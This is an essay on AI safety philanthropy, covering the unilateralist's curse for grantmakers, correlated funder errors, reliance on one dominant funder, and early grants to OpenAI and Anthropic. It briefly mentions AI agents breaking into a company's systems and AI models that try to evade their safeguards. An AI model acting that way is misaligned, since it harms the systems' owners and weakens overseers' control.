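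The size of the funders' errors matters as much as N. If the standard deviation is 1.5 instead of 1, at least one of five funders approves the test 77% of the time. Haste could widen the errors. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that the sense of extreme peril around AI should make its new donors act more urgently than earlier ones did. The spread of the funders' estimates gives an adviser a lower limit on the standard deviation of their errors. For the five readers, that limit is 0.9. The true figure could be higher, because an error that all five share does not show up as disagreement. If their errors correlate at 0.5, a visible spread of 0.9 implies a true standard deviation of about 1.3.

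If the errors stay the same size, a more harmful project is less likely to be funded. The chance that at least one of five funders approves it falls from 84% when V is −0.5 to 11% when V is −2. But grave harms are often the hardest to estimate. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that rare disasters leave little data, so people must rely on models and reach very different views. If the errors are twice as large for the project at −2, the chance that it is approved rises to 58%.

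### What shared errors change

The formula assumes that funders err independently, but they probably don't, because they share donors, advisers and an outlook. Li and Hai (2026) relax this assumption in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They study panels of AI models that vote on proposals, but the same mathematics applies to people. Each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. For any given value of the shared part, the judges err independently, so the formula applies. Averaging its result over all possible values of the shared part gives the overall chance.

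For the network-attack test, the chance that at least one funder approves comes out as follows.

| Funders | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 37% | 15.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 41% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 15.9% |

Li and Hai prove that as the correlation approaches 1, a panel of fixed size behaves like a single judge under any approval rule, which is why the last column never changes.

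Correlation between funders' errors weakens the curse, but it reduces the benefit of having many judges much more. If five funders' errors are correlated at 0.5, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average from 1.7 independent judges. If any of the five can act alone, the risk that one backs a harmful project is the same as with 3.1 independent funders. For 20 funders with the same correlation, the two figures are 1.9 and 6.1.

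Shared errors also raise the chance that every funder rejects a good project. Five funders all reject a project worth +1 about 0.01% of the time if their errors are independent, 1.5% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 15.9% of the time if the errors are identical.

The correlation between funders can differ for good and harmful projects, and Li and Hai allow for this. Funders might disagree about which research will succeed yet all overlook the same risk of misuse. The table above should be used with the correlation for harmful projects, so an adviser who estimates it from old grants should look separately at those that turned out badly.

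Li and Hai tested 28 language models on judging factual claims, mathematics and computer code. Errors by open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6, and repeated answers from the same model were usually nearly identical. These results don't transfer to human grantmakers, but funders who screen applications with the same model are likely to share its mistakes.

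### Why each funder should raise the bar

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the *winner's curse*. If every bidder honestly estimates what an item is worth and bids that amount, the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most, and so overpays. Experienced bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate. They consider what the item would be worth if everyone else had valued it lower, because that will be the case if they win.

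A funder can reason in the same way. Her decision matters only if no one else would fund the project, so she should judge it on the assumption that all the others have refused.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much this should raise her funding bar. They assume that the true values of proposals are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so half of all proposals are harmful, and that every funder knows this and uses the same bar. With two funders, the best bar is 0.54. On average, half of an estimate of +0.54 is error, so the funder's best guess of the true value is +0.27. But her approval is decisive only if the other funder's estimate fell below the bar, and taking that into account lowers her best guess by another 0.27, to zero. At any lower estimate, she should expect the project to do harm.

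The best threshold rises to 1 with four funders and, by the same calculation, to 1.13 with five. The effect on a whole field is large.

| Field | Proposals funded | Harmful share of those funded | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, bar at 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Five funders, bar at 0 | 83% | 40% | 0.21 |
| Five funders, bar at 1.13 | 51% | 19% | 0.33 |

Five funders do worse than one if they ignore the unilateralist's curse, but better than one if they allow for it by setting a higher bar, because a project then has five chances to be funded but must strongly impress at least one funder. The curse is therefore a weaker argument for having few funders than it first appears.

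The exact figures depend on the assumption that half of all proposals are harmful, which is probably too pessimistic for AI safety. If proposals were worth +1 on average, the best bar for five funders would be about 0.7, still well above zero.

With a bar of 1.13, none of the five readers would have funded the network-attack test, but two would still have funded the mirror-image good project, for which estimates ran from −0.3 to +2.1. The drawback is that all five would reject a good project worth +1 about 5% of the time, which almost never happens with a bar of zero.

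The higher bar works badly if only some funders adopt it. The chance that somebody funds the test falls from 58% to 8% when all five funders use it, but only to 51% when one does. If a sixth funder with a bar of zero joins five who use the higher bar, the chance rises from 8% to 23%. The Anthropic employees who may start giving in 2027 could easily be like the sixth funder, since a new donor has no particular reason to know how many others have already looked at a proposal.

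Telling funders that others judged a project harmful would help a great deal. Suppose the reader who put the test at +0.3 learns that four equally able funders estimated its value below zero. On the paper's assumptions, her best guess should drop from +0.15 to about −0.7. She doesn't need to know their reasons, but she does need to know that they thought the project harmful, not just that they turned it down, because funders also turn down good projects that fall outside their remit or that they can't afford.

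Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could apply the full calculation. It requires guessing how many other funders there are, and the value of a real project can seldom be expressed as a single number. Before approving a risky grant, a funder can still use a cruder version by asking whether she would want to make it if every other funder had declined on the merits.

### Which grants the model fits

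The model describes a real grant well when four conditions hold:

- One funder's money is enough to make the project happen.
- Much of the harm would fall on people other than the funder.
- Nobody can easily undo the project once it is done.
- The funders want the same outcome and disagree only about whether the project will help to bring it about.

The network-attack test meets all four conditions. Many funders can afford the $400,000 it costs, the victims of better attacks would be strangers to them, and nobody can withdraw a published test after people have copied it.

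Most AI safety grants don't meet every condition for the unilateralist's curse. A research institute that needs money from four funders can't go ahead with the support of only one. A funder who regrets backing a training fellowship can stop paying after the first group of fellows. Bostrom and colleagues say that a milder form of the curse remains when a project can be reversed, since undoing it costs money and the damage may come before anyone notices. They also mention a possible expensive tug-of-war, in which one side keeps starting the project and the other keeps stopping it.

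The condition that funders share the same aims is easy to overlook. If one funder wants to halt AI development and another wants to guide it, they may disagree about a campaign for a moratorium even when they agree on all its effects. Neither has made an error in the model's sense, so they can't use a formula about errors to decide who is right.

One participant in the online discussion *Issues with centralised grantmaking* said that spreading decisions among more people could let more harmful projects through, but that the risk probably varies with the cause and the type of project. Applying the 58% figure to every proposal in a field would badly overstate the danger.

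### Early money for AI companies

The $30 million grant to OpenAI is the best documented case of early funding for an AI company, and people in AI safety still dispute its effects. Open Philanthropy (2017), as Coefficient was then called, said it would pay $10 million a year for three years and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. It thought the money itself would probably be useful, but it made the grant mainly to gain influence at OpenAI. It argued that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

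Some of the people who fund AI safety were also among Anthropic's first large investors. Anthropic (2021) announced raising $124 million to build "reliable and steerable" AI systems. According to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*, Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX was behind the Future Fund, led the next round, and Anthropic lists Tallinn among its investors as well.

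Tallinn has been unusually open about his doubts about backing AI companies. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) quotes him as wanting "to displace money that doesn't care". By then he believed the strategy had failed, partly because the companies he had backed would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious of the leading developers. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* (2026) reports that he later told the Wall Street Journal that a company focused on safety is a great thing to have and is also proliferation.

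The amounts, the investors and the board seat are on record, but Tallinn's exact holding is not public, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. CzechCrunch cites a Forbes estimate that he invested about $60 million in total and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the listing price. He is one of AI safety's main donors, so some of that gain may fund safety work.

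Neither critics nor defenders have proved what effect these investments had on the world. Critics say the investors' money and reputation sped up a dangerous race. Defenders say the companies would have found money elsewhere and that it was better to have careful people involved in their decisions. Who is right depends on what would have happened without the investment, which nobody observed. If other investors would have paid the same amount, the safety donors did little to speed up the race, and the remaining question is whether they had any influence. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue, which is some evidence for the defenders, but it doesn't show that the board seat changed anything.

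Even if these investments did harm, the unilateralist's curse explains little of it. The OpenAI grant came from the field's largest funder rather than from one enthusiastic funder among many. Anthropic's first round had several investors, and if everyone in AI safety had refused, the company might just have raised the money outside the field.

Correlated error is a more plausible explanation. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the most important organisations of their kind. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. Four years later the Amodeis were running Anthropic, and Moskovitz was among its investors. None of this proves that the judgment was wrong, but it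 is a poor example of people reaching the same conclusion independently.

When funders' estimates of a project's value vary by much more than the value itself, each funder is about as likely to approve as to refuse. There is then a 97% chance that at least one of five independent funders will approve, whether the project is slightly good or slightly harmful. In that situation, a donor offered a similar investment would learn almost nothing from hearing that one respected, safety-minded person has invested, and much more from hearing how many people looked at the company and declined.

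### Whether history favours the people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues concede that a general rule against acting alone might not have improved history. This is the most obvious objection to such a rule, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. The paper's example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them.

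"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies to the objection that unilateral acts have often done good. People may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that went well than ones that went badly. A vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. And if other forces once made people much too deferential, the curse could have done good by pushing the other way. It would still be a bias, and it would matter more as those forces faded. The paper suggests that they have faded in science, where originality now wins prizes.

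The reply about memory is a guess, since nobody has assembled a fair sample of unilateral acts and counted the results. Doing so would be hard, because the authors say it is perhaps too soon to judge two of the paper's own cases. In the late 1970s, staff at the Progressive, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb works and published it as a protest against nuclear secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat, fearing a German bomb, broke his resolution to keep quiet about chain reactions and so set off Britain's atomic bomb project.

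The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection much further. It argues that people are still held back by conformity, group loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things, and that a general principle of restraint would only hold them back more. It praises Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, among others. In the few areas that call for special caution, such as weapons technology, the essay argues that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a project should argue from its specific harms.

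Readers of the essay replied that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good, and that the famous cases violate this assumption. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. The reply also applies to Tubman and Schindler, whose opponents were not judging human welfare impartially. It is less convincing for Semmelweis, because many of the doctors who rejected his advice on hand-washing surely wanted their patients to live. The reply also makes the curse more relevant to AI safety, where many funders came to the field because they hold similar values.

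Other readers argued that technology now makes more actions irreversible, to which the reply was that people in every age have believed this about their own. One reader proposed the maxim "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would restrain only people's actions and preserve the dissent that makes a group's judgment valuable.

For funders, the objection depends on whether something already restrains them. Small donors often follow Coefficient's lead, and few people want their name on a grant that ends in a scandal. But some funders hand out personal budgets precisely so that people will act without asking anyone.

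A mistake about this can leave good projects unfunded. Suppose fear of criticism has already raised five funders' bars to 1.13, and someone then persuades them to add another 1.13 because of the curse. A project worth +1 would then go unfunded 58% of the time. An adviser should therefore find out what bar funders really use, perhaps by asking for examples of risky projects they approved, before urging them to raise it.

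Armstrong accepts the argument and asks how often it matters in practice. Societies have often built institutions that catch individual errors. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it to the next stage of development, because later stages exist to find such problems. Markets rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas most people think worthless. Most of those ideas are worthless, but the system as a whole gains from the attempts.

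He thinks the curse deserves attention in three areas that lack such protection: small risks of extreme harm, badly regulated activities and new technologies. He gives the example of experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged these experiments, the researchers pointed to internal reviews and to reviewers whose priorities were close to their own, but those checks were designed for ordinary laboratory risks. He thinks future AI belongs in all three categories. In 2016 he explicitly excluded the AI of the day, but AI agents have since broken into a company's systems, so that exclusion is now much less convincing.

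An adviser can include Armstrong's point in the estimate by asking what could prevent the harm after the grant is made. A $25,000 pilot has to win more money before it can do much, so later funders act as a check on the first. The network-attack test would have no such check if the team published it as soon as it was finished. If the grant required an outside security review with the power to prevent publication, and the review caught three out of four harmful tests, the chance that this test would be published with money from at least one of five independent funders would fall from 58% to 14%, slightly less than the risk from a single funder with no review.

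## How to estimate the cost of a dominant funder's mistakes

Having one dominant funder makes harmful grants like the one for the $400,000 network-attack test less likely but wrong refusals more likely. If the dominant funder misjudges a whole line of work, perhaps nobody else will fund it, and years can pass before anyone notices the mistake. The harm from such mistakes depends on how often the funder is wrong, whether other funders step in, and how much money the neglected work needed.

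### The same average, with more total failures

Suppose AI safety has $90 million to spend on three research directions, and only one of them will work. Each funder puts all their money into one direction and picks the right one 70% of the time. If one funder holds the whole $90 million, the right direction gets all of it 70% of the time and nothing 30% of the time. If three funders hold $30 million each and err independently, the right direction gets nothing only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

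Real funders make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the three funders share one judgment half the time, perhaps because they all trust the same adviser, and judge separately the rest of the time. The right direction then gets no money about 16% of the time (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7%).

| Money for the right direction | One funder | Three independent funders | Three who share one judgment half the time |
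|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 2.7% | 16% |
| $30 million | – | 19% | 9% |
| $60 million | – | 44% | 22% |
| $90 million | 70% | 34% | 52% |
| Average | $63 million | $63 million | $63 million |

A donor who compared these structures by the average amount of money well spent would see no difference between them. Correlated errors don't change the average, but they make both complete success and complete failure more likely.

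If the funders share one judgment half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more funders of the same kind barely helps, because even ten of them would leave the right direction unfunded 15% of the time. Adding one funder whose errors are independent of the others' would cut that chance from 16% to 5%. Even if this independent funder were wrong half the time, the chance would fall to 8%, so a less accurate funder can be more useful than another of the same kind.

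The calculation also works for a field where the funders are unequal. Let e be the chance that the dominant funder misjudges the right direction, and c the chance that nobody else funds it when that happens. The chance that it goes unfunded is

U = e × c.

Suppose each funder wrongly rejects a good project 30% of the time (e = 0.3). When one funder makes this mistake, the chance that no other funder backs the project (c) is 1 if there are no other funders. It is 0.09 if two others judge independently, and 0.545 if all three share a judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise.

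An adviser can estimate c by following up 30 or so serious applicants whom the dominant funder turned down and counting how many found the money elsewhere within a year. Estimating e is harder. One way is to list the research directions that people in the field now think are important and look up when the dominant funder first paid for each. But many of the people who would draw up the list owe their jobs to that funder, so people who don't should suggest a few of the directions.

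### When one good approach is enough

How much the 16% or 30% matters depends on how much of the $90 million the right direction needs. If it needs $30 million, the field succeeds 70% of the time with one funder, 84% with three who share a judgment half the time, and 97% with three independent funders. If it needs $60 million, three independent funders succeed 78% of the time, still more than one funder's 70%. If it needs the whole $90 million, one funder does better, because three independent funders all pick the right direction only 34% of the time.

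A dominant funder's mistakes do the most harm when success needs only one good approach and a modest share of the field's money would be enough to sustain it. Research into how to make AI systems reliably follow their developers' intentions may be like this, since one successful method could make up for many failed ones.

Other safety work needs several things to go right together, and there a shared judgment that is usually right is an asset. Suppose a company can deploy a model safely only if researchers solve three separate problems, each handled by an independent funder. If each funder chooses well 70% of the time, all three do so 34% of the time. A single funder with the same accuracy, whose errors on the three problems all come from one underlying belief, gets all three right 70% of the time. Security work is similar, because an attacker needs only one gap.

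A dominant funder may also correct its mistakes over time. If it reconsiders its choice of direction every two years and corrects half of its errors each time, the chance that the right direction is still unfunded falls from 30% to 15% after two years and 7.5% after four. Whether that is fast enough depends on how soon the work has to be finished. A donor who expects dangerous AI systems within three years should worry much more about slow correction than one who expects them in twenty.

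### What Coefficient missed, and who else paid

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges cases in which the staff wished other funders had made different bets from theirs. For example, the staff had concluded that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, but they acted on this slowly and were still catching up in October 2025. They were glad AISTOF, the fund for urgent gaps, had paid for some of the work in the meantime.

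In this case c was below 1, though the rescue was small. A fund of AISTOF's size can sustain a research direction, which matters a great deal if one good approach is enough, but it can't replace Coefficient, which gave 27 times as much in 2025.

The admission is much less useful for estimating e. It doesn't include a count of good and bad bets, and it can cover only the mistakes that Coefficient's staff have noticed. They were also trying to attract donors, which gave them a reason to stress the gaps. But in the same article they recommended AISTOF and Longview as independent advisers, which an organisation that only wanted more money under its own control would be unlikely to do.

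Coefficient Giving's staff say they can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants they would make with Good Ventures' money. If Good Ventures could fund everything its advisers thought worth funding, it would move money into those grants until the difference disappeared. The difference is therefore a rough measure of what the field loses by depending on one donor.

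Some of that loss isn't due to mistakes. A conservative policy group is more persuasive with recognisably conservative funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another funder can let them accept about one more from Good Ventures. The multiple is also Coefficient's estimate of the value of its own advice. An adviser could test it by asking an evaluator outside Coefficient's circle to rank a sample of both kinds of grant without knowing which is which.

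Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the building of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She says she now knows that the real motive was to serve Anthropic's interests, and that the staff lied to her.

The two organisations do have close ties. Transformer points out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. But staff who sincerely thought that a campaign for a pause would fail, or would harm other safety work, would have refused too. So the ties don't establish why Open Philanthropy made the decision, though they are a good reason for an outsider to review it.

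The motive still affects the estimate. An honest misjudgment about one campaign is weak evidence about the next grant, but a conflict of interest would bias every decision that affects Anthropic's business in the same direction, so e would be higher for all groups that want to slow the company down. Elmore also complains that many people in effective altruism deferred to Open Philanthropy. To the extent that they did, c was higher too.

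At least one funder did not follow Open Philanthropy in refusing Elmore's group. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000 to the group from the institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. That sum is small compared with what the dominant funder could have paid. Someone who thinks the campaign harmful will count the smaller budget as a benefit of having a dominant funder.

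### One large bet on OpenAI

A dominant funder can also make one grant so large that the decision matters more than most of its others. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. If that count is right, a mistake about OpenAI would have affected more than half of the money Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety.

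Hoffman also thought that OpenAI's main gain might have been Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project, rather than the money. If $30 million meant little to OpenAI, he argued, it must have wanted something else in return for the board seat. Any harm from that endorsement would remain even if other investors would gladly have supplied the money. The harm is also greater when the funder is dominant, because other donors and job-seekers treat its approval as a guide.

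In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, participants argued over the grant's effect. One of them, who had gone back to messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. This person thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised funds and created its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant may have slowed OpenAI's commercialization. Another possibility was that the other early donors would have given more.

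A critic replied that frontier research is unpredictable, so extra money buys extra chances of a breakthrough. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a result that brings in large investors. An organisation with no other money would have a 26% chance of success with 30 draws. If OpenAI could already afford 200 draws, 30 more would raise its chance only from 87% to 90%. The critic accepted that the increase must be small if OpenAI had access to much more money. The other side answered that OpenAI's first backers had offered up to $1 billion, and that research companies can usually raise their next round with achievements smaller than a breakthrough.

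The grant probably displaced little other work. In *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Alexander Berger writes that Open Philanthropy's main difficulty in that period was finding enough outstanding grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets. A dominant funder with spare money can make a large bad bet without taking funding from other projects. The same bet would displace more work today, now that Coefficient considers the field short of money.

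The board seat is harder to value. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) said that staff planned to ask, at yearly reviews and a fuller one after three years, whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether the two sides still agreed on the main risks, and whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing them. These were good questions to write down in advance, but the participant who had talked to Karnofsky said that legal limits might keep some answers from becoming public and that one board member's influence is difficult to trace. This person would say only that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance.

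Outsiders can't use the OpenAI grant to estimate e without the answers. A dominant funder could make its next large bet more informative by agreeing at the start on an outsider who will see the confidential material and publish a verdict.

### When the donor changes his mind or loses his fortune

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several areas and, by default, enter no new ones for a while. The cuts came to less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said the decision was its alone, apologised to the grantees, and conceded that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities behind.

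So the donor withdrew without having concluded that the work was bad. In *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that he generally thought all the areas were valuable, but that he could not separate himself from responsibility for every grantee and had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default. He said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than money. Critics in the discussion suspected that he was mainly protecting his reputation, but he called that description too narrow.

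An estimate of e for a dominant funder should include changes of mind as well as errors of judgment, because a grantee loses the same money either way. The size of a cut relative to the funder's budget is also a poor guide to the harm, because an area that takes 1% of Good Ventures' budget may rely on Good Ventures for 90% of its funding.

After Good Ventures withdrew, some areas found more replacement funding than others. According to the opening post of *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list of the areas they were leaving, which made it harder for other donors to step in. In the same discussion, a contributor from the research group Rethink Priorities reported that Good Ventures had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund, another foundation,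 had promised to sustain the group's research on insect welfare through 2026, but the group's other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Its research on whether digital minds might be sentient had attracted some new money but no long-term commitment.

Most of that is animal welfare, but digital minds are close to AI safety. In 2024 Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore the subject, but Good Ventures did not want to fund it. On 1 October 2025 Berger wrote that Good Ventures was open to it again, and also to a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. The refusal had lasted about 16 months. That may be a minor delay for an established research group with other income, but it's long enough for a new one to break up and its members to take other jobs.

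Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. He added that more funders would reduce the time and energy that Good Ventures has to spend because of its size. If he is right, dominance helped cause the withdrawal, because a couple who fund nearly everything in a field will hear complaints about nearly all of it and may respond by funding less.

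Funding can also disappear faster, as it did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022. According to Transformer, the collapse hurt non-profits that had relied on the fund's promises, and some recipients also faced demands to return money they had already received. Such a demand can be much worse than a broken promise. Suppose the research group that spends $6 million a year, $4 million of it from one funder, has $3 million in reserve. If the funder stops paying, the group can last about nine months. If it must also return the $4 million it received last year, it is insolvent immediately.

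Transformer quotes Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, as saying that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Grantees risk losing future grants when a donor's wealth falls, but fraud by the donor can also put the grants they have already received at risk.

Having several funders doesn't reduce the average loss from events like this, but it makes each one easier for the field to survive. Suppose each funder has a 2% chance of collapsing in a given year. If one funder provides all the money, the field has a 2% chance of losing everything. With five equal funders whose collapses are independent, the chance that at least one collapses rises to 9.6%, but the field then usually loses only a fifth of its money. The chance that two or more collapse in the same year is 0.4%. The average loss is 2%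 of the budget in both cases.

FTX was never AI safety's dominant funder, and Open Philanthropy was still there after it failed, so the episode is partly evidence for having more than one source of money. Moskovitz wrote that when FTX arrived, the field seemed to him to be gaining more than one centre, and that FTX's disappearance turned his attention back to the problem. Another participant thought that FTX had rushed money into projects that made effective altruism and Open Philanthropy look bad. If so, a scandal at one funder can damage the reputations of others in the field, even if their money and decisions are separate.

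### How the largest funder influences people who never apply

Counting refusals would miss any project that its founders dropped or changed because they expected the dominant funder to dislike it. In the Good Ventures discussion, a grantee from Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the online forum LessWrong, called the new policy a blacklist and predicted that it would discourage people from following arguments to unpopular conclusions. Moskovitz replied that he had not intended a chilling effect. Based on the grantee's account of how people felt, he accepted that his decisions had caused one and said he would try to reduce it.

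The same grantee complained more specifically that, over several years, Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help more donors distribute money. Another participant objected that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for these, because a project that relied on Open Philanthropy's money would not have been independent. The grantee answered that the request had been for development and running costs, not money to give away, and that Lightspeed was intended to bring in donors beyond Tallinn. Moskovitz was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded people from this work, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost.

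This is one side's memory of private conversations, so it can't show how common such discouragement was. Discouragement would matter because independent funders lose much of their value if they all choose from proposals written to please one of them. In the earlier example of $90 million and three independent funders, when the largest is wrong, the other two should fund the right direction 91% of the time. But if, half the time, the researchers who would have proposed that direction see that the largest funder dislikes it and propose something else, the other two have no such proposal to fund. The right direction then goes without money 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09) of the time, or about 16%, the same as for three funders who share one judgment half the time.

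A funder's mistake can also spread through people's careers and last longer as a result. Coefficient has paid for BlueDot's courses, which more than 4,500 people had taken by October 2025, and for MATS, which says that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. It also funds scholarships and many of the organisations where these people later look for jobs. If its view of the field is wrong, people may spend years learning the wrong skills, and some will not retrain when Coefficient changes its mind.

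But things other than money also attract researchers, and Coefficient's own staff attribute much of the growth in the number of qualified people to AI progress. MATS also has other funders. Nobody seems to have measured how much Coefficient's grants influence which research directions people choose, as opposed to whether they enter AI safety at all.

The best measurements of a dominant figure's effect on outsiders come from studies of medical and biological research. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They identified 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared how the number of papers published there changed after the death with the change in 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were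 still alive.

After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The newcomers' gains were largest in the top 1% of papers by citations, where their output rose by about 38%, while their output of little-cited papers hardly changed. Most of the newcomers came from other subfields and had not been the star's rivals. They worked on the subfield's central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere.

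Very few of the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a star's presence alone was enough to deter outsiders. Control of money may have mattered more after the death. When the most eminent stars died, outsiders' output rose by 14% in subfields where few of the star's collaborators had served on NIH panels, but did not rise where more had. This is only a correlation, and the second group of subfields was small.

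There are several reasons to doubt that these numbers transfer to AI safety funding:

- When a scientist died, the NIH went on funding the subfield. If Coefficient disappeared, much of the field's money would go with it.
- The newcomers did not publish more in total. They moved their effort from other subfields, so part of the gain in one place was a loss in another.
- A donor usually wants to know what happens when a second large funder arrives, and the study measured what happens when a leader leaves.
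- Biomedical subfields are mature, with settled methods and plenty of journals. Azoulay and colleagues themselves warn against applying their results to sciences with a different structure.

They also think the stars probably did much more good than harm over their whole careers, which comparing the years just before and after a death can't measure.

The study is still useful as evidence of how people behave near a dominant figure. Outsiders stayed away without being turned down. Applicants whom Coefficient refused will therefore know only part of what AI safety loses through its size. An adviser who wants to estimate that loss should also interview some people who considered applying and didn't, and a few competent researchers in neighbouring fields who never considered it.

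### What a large expert funder does better

All the calculations so far have given every funder the same 30% chance of being wrong, but there are reasons to expect a large funder to do better. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes how the organization spent its first decade studying grantmaking, cause selection and the history of philanthropy, and building a team able to distribute billions of dollars. By then some of its early grants were old enough to show signs of their effects. A donor who chooses grants in the spare time around a demanding job has no comparable research, staff or record of past grants to draw on.

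The formula gives the error rate at which one large funder does as well as several smaller ones. To match three funders who share a judgment half the time, the large funder must cut its error rate from 30% to 16%, which an expert team might well manage. If the three are fully independent, it must be wrong no more than 2.7% of the time, which is hard to believe of anyone choosing between research directions in a young field. The case for a dominant funder therefore depends heavily on how independent the other funders would be, and is strongest if most of them would copy it anyway.

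A large funder can also consult widely, but the benefit depends on whom it consults. Before the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's staff talked to safety organisations, AI laboratories and its own technical advisers, two of whom were OpenAI researchers. Most donors would consult fewer people, but this group was poorly placed to correct beliefs that its members shared. Coefficient also advises more than 20 donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, and they can adopt its blind spots along with its expertise.

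Coefficient Giving bases much of its case on the projects it has funded. Redwood's early work on keeping control of AI models that try to evade their safeguards has spread to organizations such as the UK AI Security Institute. Epoch AI publishes data on AI progress that companies have little commercial reason to collect, and the British government has cited it. Coefficient also counts Cybench among its successes. Cybench tests AI models' ability to break into computer systems, much like the $400,000 test in the running example, and evaluators now use it on new models before release.

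Coefficient chose the list from its own successful grants, so we can't use it to tell how often its grants fail. Some of the successes also didn't need a large funder, since many donors could have afforded a university benchmark like Cybench. But few could make grants as large as Coefficient's to Redwood and Resolution. Concentrated funding has the advantage for projects on that scale, as it did when the right direction needed the whole $90 million.

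A dominant funder can also hold back projects that would hurt the field's reputation. One participant in the Good Ventures discussion doubted that the field could have both more funders and better public relations, because new funders might care less about damage to everyone else. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project becomes more likely to go ahead as more funders can back it alone, and a second large funder would make the problem somewhat worse.

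Adding a second funder can help even when the dominant funder is very good. Suppose Coefficient is wrong about the right direction only 10% of the time. Adding an independent funder who is wrong 30% of the time would cut the chance that the direction gets no funding from 10% to 3%. The second funder could have less skill and a smaller budget than Coefficient, as long as its errors were independent of Coefficient's and it had enough money to keep the work going until Coefficient changed its mind.

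## How many funders should have to agree to a grant

A second independent funder gives applicants another chance at a grant, which makes both good and harmful projects more likely to be funded. Funders can keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger if they agree to fund a project only when more than one of them approves. With five funders, the number of approvals required could be anything from one to five, and the best number is usually in the middle.

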